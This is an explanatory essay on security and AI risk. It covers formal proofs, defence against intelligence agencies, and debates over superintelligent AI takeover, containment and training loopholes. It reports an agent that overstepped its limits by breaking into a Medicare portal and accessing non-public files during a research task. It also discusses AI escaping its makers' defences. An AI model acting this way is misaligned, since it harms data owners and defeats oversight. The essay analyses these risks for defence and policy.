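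People still have to read carefully what a proof establishes. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor. The proof shows that certain test programs built from the library, which do one thing at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other programs that use the library differently. A proof about memory errors also doesn't show that a program checks passwords correctly, and if the stated property is wrong or incomplete, the program may be unsafe even though the proof is valid.

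A few proofs also add little protection to a large system. Suppose a phone has 100 exposed components, each with a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker in. The chance of at least one flaw is 63%. If proofs rule out such flaws in ten components, the chance falls only to 60%. Proofs for 90 would lower it to 10%, so most of the benefit comes from the later proofs, unless the developers know which components attackers are most likely to use and start with those.

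### The price of resisting an agency

Against an intelligence agency, these proofs could make the most difference on phones. The example proof rules out memory errors, the flaws that known commercial spyware exploits. If phone makers could remove most of these errors, exploit chains would become scarcer and more expensive, while phone owners would pay almost nothing extra. But AI makes the remaining flaws cheaper to find, so the price of exploit chains could fall until phone makers have examined or proved most of the code that attackers can reach.

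Agencies can also break in without exploiting memory errors. A proof of memory safety would not have kept the SVR out of Microsoft, but an AI agent that searched the network for forgotten accounts might have. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, a company with a network like Zero Energy could run such a search every week for under $9,000 a year. A larger network would cost more to search, and the company would need the developer's permission to use a model this way and someone to fix what it found. The search would still cost far less than a team of human testers, so many companies could now afford serious protection against an agency's routine operations for the first time.

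The weekly search would do much less against a top-priority operation. No search of Hezbollah's computers would have found the explosive in its pagers, and an agency that can't find a flaw can still bribe an employee. Agencies will also use AI to attack more of the targets they used to leave alone for lack of staff. An agency that could run only ten difficult operations a year would never have chosen a small supplier as a target, but it might if it could run a hundred. The supplier may then need the weekly search just to stay as safe as it was.

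## When the AI system is the adversary

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into an Australian government website. Apparently nobody chose that target, whereas spies and criminals choose their victims even when AI does most of the work. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the two-tier rule has no obvious place for such a system. Today's agents resemble intermediate attackers. Some researchers fear a much more capable AI, against which everyone would be as helpless as Mickens's reader is against the Mossad. The comparison to an intelligence agency is only an analogy, and AI researchers disagree about whether to think of AI as an opponent at all.

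### The Medicare portal

According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that this happened during the research task. The agent therefore seems to have pursued roughly the goal people had given it, by means nobody had authorized. This misalignment is milder than hostility, but the difference matters little to the owner of the files.

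Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. His government did not learn of the breach until September. Kobie (2026) reported for the news site IT Pro that Albanese thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government as well.

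Whether basic care would have prevented the breach depends on how the agent got in. Updating the software promptly would have closed a known flaw, and a second login factor would have made a guessed password useless. Neither would have stopped an agent that found a new flaw, but the portal's operators could still have limited the damage by keeping non-public files off a public-facing server. Ordinary precautions would probably have been enough, as Britain's NCSC found for nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it examined. OpenAI could also have reduced the risk by letting the agent use only sites and methods that a person had approved.

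### The argument for the top tier

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In 2017 he wrote two fictional dialogues about what AI developers should learn from computer security. In one of them, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist called Amber suggests something close to the first half of the two-tier rule. She doubts that exotic software attacks are likely and thinks security professionals should mainly worry about people who choose "password" as their password. Coral, a security professional, answers that anyone who wants to resist major governments has to deal with both problems.

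Coral asks Amber to imagine a program that accepts a kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. An input chosen without regard to the flaw has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of triggering it, so trying a billion inputs a second would not trigger it before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly. Yudkowsky thinks the danger doesn't require malice, because any search that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never considered.

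Many programmers respond by imagining attacks and blocking each one, which Yudkowsky calls "ordinary paranoia". To protect a file of passwords, such a programmer might encrypt it and hide the key, then encrypt that key and hide another, until there are seven keys in seven places. If a thief had an independent 50% chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.8%. But a thief who finds a way to read the whole disk gets every key at once. If there is a 10% chance of that, the total risk is nearly 11%, and an eighth key would hardly change it. Storing only hashes is better because the computer then has no passwords to steal, so the programmer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk.

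Yudkowsky wants AI developers to remove assumptions in the same way. When someone told him that an AI was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight, while nobody was watching, he replied that its designers should not have to guess how fast it might improve. They should make it stop after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a person to check it. They should also let it use only approved methods, because a list of forbidden ones will leave out whatever nobody thought of. More generally, Yudkowsky argues that an AI should "never be running a search that will hurt you" if it succeeds. If an AI is looking for a way past its makers' defenses, the makers are safe only as long as it fails to find one, and a much smarter AI will probably find one they never imagined.

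In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral doubts that companies will manage this. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods, and its leader plans to think about security once he has a working prototype. Coral says that security can't be added afterward, and that a project this new has no established good practice to copy. A careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer than a careless one, whichever is less, so the careless one is likely to reach the market first.

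Coral also doesn't think a little good advice would save the company. If the odds against a secure product are a million to one, advice that improves those odds fivefold raises the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same advice would raise a 15% chance to 47%, so it helps a fairly good project a great deal but makes almost no difference to a hopeless one.

Coral accepts that companies can sensibly fix bugs as they appear if their software can't destroy anything important. One critic of the dialogue thought even this was too strict, and gave the example of PayPal, which did not expect to have to fight fraud but succeeded largely because it learned to. PayPal handled money, so its mistakes were costly, but it survived them and could try again.

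### Getting it right the first time

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody would get to try again with a superintelligence. By this they mean an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. They are not describing today's systems, and they don't predict when a superintelligence will arrive. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler summarizes their reasoning in his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It goes roughly as follows:

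1. Today's training methods can push an AI in a general direction but can't give it precise goals, so a superintelligence would end up with goals that nobody intended.
2. It could achieve those goals better without thriving humans, who use resources it needs and might build a rival.
3. It would be capable of killing everyone, even if people had taken reasonable precautions.
4. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to do this, and the methods then have to work the first time on one that is strong enough.

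The book does not try to predict how a superintelligence would win. It compares the situation to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where a person can be sure of losing without knowing which moves Stockfish will make. Mickens's joke has the same structure, since it doesn't matter whether the Mossad uses a phone made of uranium or something else. *The Problem*, another MIRI text, adds that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at human level.

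The chess comparison also suggests that superior play can't make up for every disadvantage. A grandmaster who started with an extra queen and rook would probably beat Stockfish. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* concludes from chess programs that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Its author also suspects that an advanced AI's inventions would mostly be things people had at least considered, even if they had never made them work. If so, the defender's list of possible attacks may be more complete than Yudkowsky fears. But having thought of an attack helps only a little if nobody can stop it. Hezbollah, for example, knew that its enemy might tamper with its equipment and still handed out the pagers.

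The book's chapter on such a conflict is called "We'd Lose", though its online *Resources for Chapter 6* more cautiously call containing a superintelligence "a dicey affair". *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues instead that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. Humanity could survive if the AI faced other AIs of similar ability that worked for people, or if it needed people to run its power stations and chip factories for some years. Neither condition would last forever, but either could give people the second attempt that Yudkowsky and Soares rule out.

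The book's argument for getting it right the first time is hard to dismiss if such an AI exists and has hostile goals. Adler considers whether developers could detect a failure early and switch the system off before it escaped. He thinks something like this should help, but points out that the detection would then have to work the first time. The assumption of hostile goals is more doubtful, because the whole argument depends on training producing an opponent.

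### Whether training creates an opponent

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that computer security is a poor model for training AI, because nobody is trying to make the training fail. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, since attackers study it and change their methods. But if a training method produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, the training process won't adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a solution.

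He also thinks that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be reliable. Engineers can swap neighboring layers of a model, join parts of different models or double a model's size, and the result often works about as well or better. Rearranging the steps of an encryption scheme would usually make it produce nonsense or become insecure.

Pope agrees that people attack AI models that are in use, for example by writing requests meant to get around the rules. But the user is the hostile party in these cases, and a model with good values might even try to avoid being tricked. He also accepts that a bad enough failure in training would produce a hostile AI. He doubts that any defense could withstand every hostile intelligence, so he wants developers to avoid creating a hostile AI at all. Yudkowsky wants this too, and they mainly disagree about how hard it is.

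Some of Pope's critics replied that training can find flaws without being hostile. It searches for whatever gets a high score, so a loophole in the scoring may produce an AI that exploits it. Yudkowsky made a similar point about search in 2017. The Medicare breach may be a small example, if the agent's training rewarded finding data more consistently than it penalized trespassing. If the critics are right, unintended behavior is more likely, but a scoring loophole might lead an AI to cut corners without giving it the goal of getting rid of its makers.

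Pope's 99% is also less comforting if one failure is enough to ruin everything. If developers train 20 superintelligent models, each with an independent 1% chance of turning out hostile, the chance of at least one hostile model is 18%. That figure is only an illustration, and other models might be able to contain the hostile one. But developers would also struggle to tell whether the real failure rate was 1% or 30%, because they can safely measure it only on weaker models. Pope would expect the results to carry over fairly well, as they often do when engineers make a model bigger, while Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to face choices that never arose in testing.

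### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the top-tier opponent is a coherent idea. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They think people can control AI too, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that controlling it will make up a growing share of human work.

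Much of their case is about how slowly institutions change. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity had still not made factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Dangerous uses of technology spread especially slowly. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals, and regulators have good reason to demand more evidence before they allow such uses. Accidents can also lead to new rules. After the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs on trading included circuit breakers.

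Narayanan and Kapoor call their overall approach to catastrophic risks resilience. A resilient society doesn't need to predict each failure, because it can limit the damage and adapt. This would mean treating a misaligned AI much as a sensible company treats intermediate attackers, by making intrusions rarer, noticing them sooner and keeping good backups. When Narayanan asks how prepared we are for catastrophic risks in his slides on their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, he answers, "We have work to do but we're on track."

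The essay's statements about what AI can do are out of date. In April 2025, it said that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but appeared modest, and that a gap between capability and reliability was a major barrier to useful agents. Agents can now finish long and difficult tasks, such as Claude's software proofs and GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins to the UK AI Security Institute's test network. The Medicare breach suggests that agents are still unreliable in a different way, since the agent was skilled enough to get into the portal but did not respect its limits.

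These results don't refute the essay's main argument, which allows for AI methods to improve at any speed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects on society would still take decades, because people and organizations have to change their habits. Verizon's data provide some evidence for this, since they show that organizations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are already exploiting. But a society that adapts slowly is also slow to defend itself. Criminals began using AI agents widely within a few months in 2026, since they needed no regulator's approval and could tolerate mistakes. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks therefore protects people from accidents with AI more than from an agent that breaks in from outside.

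Other writers dispute the essay's premises. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of its theses, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can control AI safely without aligning it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from 2026, objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The critique still allows that some of the essay's policies may be right, for nearly the opposite reasons. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they never meant to trivialize the task of adapting to AI. They suggest that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had still made clear that they opposed treating AI as an exception.

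The case for resilience would be strongest if there were a long middle period in which AI systems could do serious damage but people could still stop them. The book's division into before and after leaves little room for such a period, just as Mickens leaves little room for intermediate attackers. The Medicare agent shows that AI systems that are nowhere near unstoppable can already cause harm nobody intended. People could learn a lot from incidents like this before a worse one, but only if they hear about them, and the Australian government didn't hear about this one for about three months.

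### An adversary that someone has to build

Hezbollah can't stop Israel from having a Mossad, but a superintelligence will exist only if somebody builds it, and its developers will decide how to train it. They can therefore reduce p, the chance of attack in the expected-loss formula, in a way that no ordinary defender can, so the book's conclusion is less hopeless than the joke's. Mickens suggests moving into a submarine, which won't work, while Yudkowsky and Soares want countries to stop the research until scientists know how to direct an AI's goals. They don't think alignment is impossible, and they hope humanity will eventually build superintelligence.

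But only a few companies and governments can make that choice. The people who ran the Medicare portal had no say in how OpenAI trained its agent, so to them the agent was as much an outside attacker as a foreign spy. A single developer doesn't have full control either, because if it stops, its competitors may continue, perhaps with weights that a state has stolen. The book therefore proposes a treaty under which governments would monitor the most powerful AI chips and restrict the publication of research that could bring superintelligence closer. Adler suggests that companies promise to stop if the others do. Such a promise hardly constrains a company unless its rivals accept, but he knew of no company that had publicly made one when he wrote his review.

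### An insider with new abilities

An intelligence agency usually has to break into its target's systems, while an AI may already be inside them. Its developer runs it on company computers, and customers give it logins so that it can answer their email or write their software. Basic care is mostly designed to keep strangers out. A second login factor doesn't stop a program that its owner has already logged in, and caution with unexpected messages doesn't help if the message comes from the company's own assistant. The closest human comparison is Peter Williams, who stole his employer's hacking tools using the access his job gave him. The most useful precaution against such an insider is to give it only the access each task requires.

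Starting inside also puts the AI at a disadvantage, because its developers can examine it, test it in thousands of invented situations and retrain it if they dislike the results. No target of the Mossad can do that to the Mossad's agents. But an AI can pass this many tests and still misbehave often in use. If it behaves well in all of 1,000 tests, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An AI that carries out a million tasks a day could then misbehave 3,000 times a day. Developers also learn little from the tests about situations unlike the ones they included, and those are the situations where Yudkowsky expects trouble.

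An AI's tier can also rise much faster than a human attacker's. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the UK institute's test, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed it. A company that had judged the older model too weak to threaten a well-run network would have needed a new threat model as soon as it installed the update. Human attackers improve too, but more slowly, and they don't all improve at once.

Yudkowsky's advice to make an AI stop and wait for approval is useful even to people who think his fears are exaggerated. A company could withdraw an agent's permissions whenever its model changes, and restore them only after testing the new version. This would take some time with every update, but the company wouldn't have to predict how much better the next model will be.

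### A small chance of an enormous loss

The private person in the earlier example could ignore intelligence agencies because an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of costing $1 million. The same reasoning gives a very different answer if the possible loss is everyone's life. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Adler considers it outlandish to tolerate even a 1–2% chance if anything can be done about it, and a 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

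These probabilities are all guesses, not frequencies from past cases. In the chlorine plant example, guesses like these could justify spending almost anything, so the answer was useless. The problem is less serious here because any probability from 0.1% to 10% would justify a very large effort. But a large enough loss can make any invented probability look important, and someone could use the same arithmetic to demand protection against an alien invasion. The estimate has to rest on reasons to think the danger is real, such as training that produces unintended goals and models whose abilities are still growing quickly.

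A large expected loss also doesn't justify every measure against it. In the formula, a defense is worth only the share of the loss it prevents, and a badly designed law might prevent none. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a rule that only a few approved companies could build advanced models might make those companies very powerful and leave fewer outsiders able to find their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a treaty would mean giving up valuable advances, but think it is worth it. Requiring developers to report breaches within days would mean giving up far less, and people on both sides could support it without first agreeing on the probability of disaster.
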